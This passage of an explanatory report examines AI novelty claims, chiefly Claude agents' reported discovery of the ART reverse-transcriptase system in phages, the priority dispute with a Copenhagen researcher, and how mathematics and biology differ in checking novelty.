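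A proper search would be laborious but possible. Checking all 372 families would take at most about 1,500 hours if two experts spent up to two hours each on every family, as in the protocol described earlier. A random sample of 100 families would take at most 400 hours and give a usable estimate. Until someone publishes such a search, the results are best described as answers to problems believed to be open. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI claims on open problems, similarly presents its table as evidence of the kinds of claims people are making, not as a definitive count of the problems AI has solved.

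### An enzyme system in virus DNA

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found it autonomously, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for this enzyme sits beside a partner gene of unknown function and a row of regularly spaced DNA repeats. Such repeats attract attention because biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

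*AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) describes the screening. Scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases in a large collection of DNA sequences. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They began with nearly 200,000 of the enzymes, narrowed these to about 3,500 candidate systems and concentrated on 20. One agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw sequence next to an unusual enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeating units and searched the literature, then submitted the system to human reviewers as new.

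Human scientists did the laboratory work. In their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that infected bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats, in separate units. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery.

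Comparing the enzyme with known families and searching the literature are reasonable novelty checks, but they cover only what biologists have published or deposited in databases. The challenge to the enzyme's novelty came from neither source.

### The priority dispute

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the pattern. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he says his unpublished doctoral work described it first. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude,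 and the new finding matched their work. Anthropic denies that it learned of the pattern from those conversations.

These claims concern different kinds of novelty, and both sides could be largely right. If Mestre's account is accurate, the pattern was not new to everyone, but it could still have been new to the published literature, which is what Claude's search could test. A doctoral student who has worked on something for four years has a strong moral claim to recognition, but Anthropic's agents could not have found an unpublished thesis in a literature search or cited it.

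Whether Claude found the pattern independently is a separate question. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude identifying the system by examining its DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the run but, like Aletheia's logs, do not show what the model absorbed in training. However, a match between Mestre's work and Claude's result does not show that one came from the other, because both were looking at the same kind of enzyme and anyone who reads the right stretch of sequence can see the repeats.

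Documents could settle much of this. Dated thesis drafts, data files or messages to colleagues would show what Mestre's team knew and when. Anthropic could determine whether the conversations were in the training data of the model it used. An independent person could examine the records without publishing the chats or the thesis. Someone could also ask the same model, without giving it any sequences, what unusual structures occur beside reverse transcriptases in phages. If it described the pattern, that would be evidence against an independent discovery, but a failure to describe it would prove little.

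Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, was still covering the dispute on 8 October, and Recul on 16 October.

### Is a pattern a discovery?

A separate objection is that nobody knows what the system does, so it is too early to claim a discovery. Anthropic acknowledges in the description on its announcement page, last modified on 28 October, that the function is still unknown.

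The finding's first claim is that some phages carry these enzymes together with a partner gene and an array of repeats. The second is that the array produces distinct RNAs during infection. Other biologists can test both claims, and Anthropic has evidence for them. A third claim, that the RNAs direct the enzyme to particular targets, would make the system much more like CRISPR. Yoon and colleagues only suggest something of this sort, and it is so far a hypothesis.

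The objection is therefore right about the third claim but seems too strict about the first two. The repeats that led to CRISPR were worth reporting before anyone understood them. But CRISPR was chosen as a comparison with hindsight. Biologists have presumably noticed many odd patterns that never led to a discovery, so the comparison is weak evidence of how important this one will be. Calling ART a new family of genes with an unknown function would claim about as much as the evidence supports, provided no earlier publication is found.

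### What each field's records make checkable

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What the finding says | An exact statement, once people agree on its wording | A pattern with several features, some open to interpretation |
| Whether it is correct | Anyone with the training can read the proof, and a computer can check a Lean version | Other laboratories have to repeat the analysis and the experiments |
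| Whether anyone had asked | Lists of open problems, accurate mainly for famous ones | Usually no record |
| Where prior sources turn up | Papers, blogs, competition questions, forum comments | Papers, databases, theses, unpublished laboratory data |
| Confirming a proposed source | Read the two proofs side by side | Compare sequences and descriptions, if the other team will share them |

Checking novelty was easier in mathematics than in biology, mainly because the prior sources were public. Once someone had pointed to the olympiad question or the comment on problem 367, anyone could open it and see the match, which settled the argument. A mathematical novelty claim can therefore fail whenever someone finds an earlier source, as the falling count in Feng and colleagues' study shows.

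One advantage in biology is that the raw data is in shared databases, so other scientists can retrieve the phage sequences and confirm that the repeats are there. But a sequence in a database is not a prior source for the finding, because someone can deposit it without noticing the pattern. The same was true of the lidar data used to find the Maya site. A database search can show that the pattern exists, and perhaps how widespread it is, but not who saw it first.

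Unpublished work is a problem in mathematics too, but probably matters more in biology, where a team may notice a pattern and then spend years on experiments before publishing it. AI agents that can survey 200,000 enzymes in a day make that delay riskier. A researcher can protect a claim by posting a short dated description, as van Doorn in effect did with a forum comment. But publishing early also helps competitors, so some researchers will reasonably prefer to deposit a sealed, time-stamped record that they can open if someone else announces the same finding.
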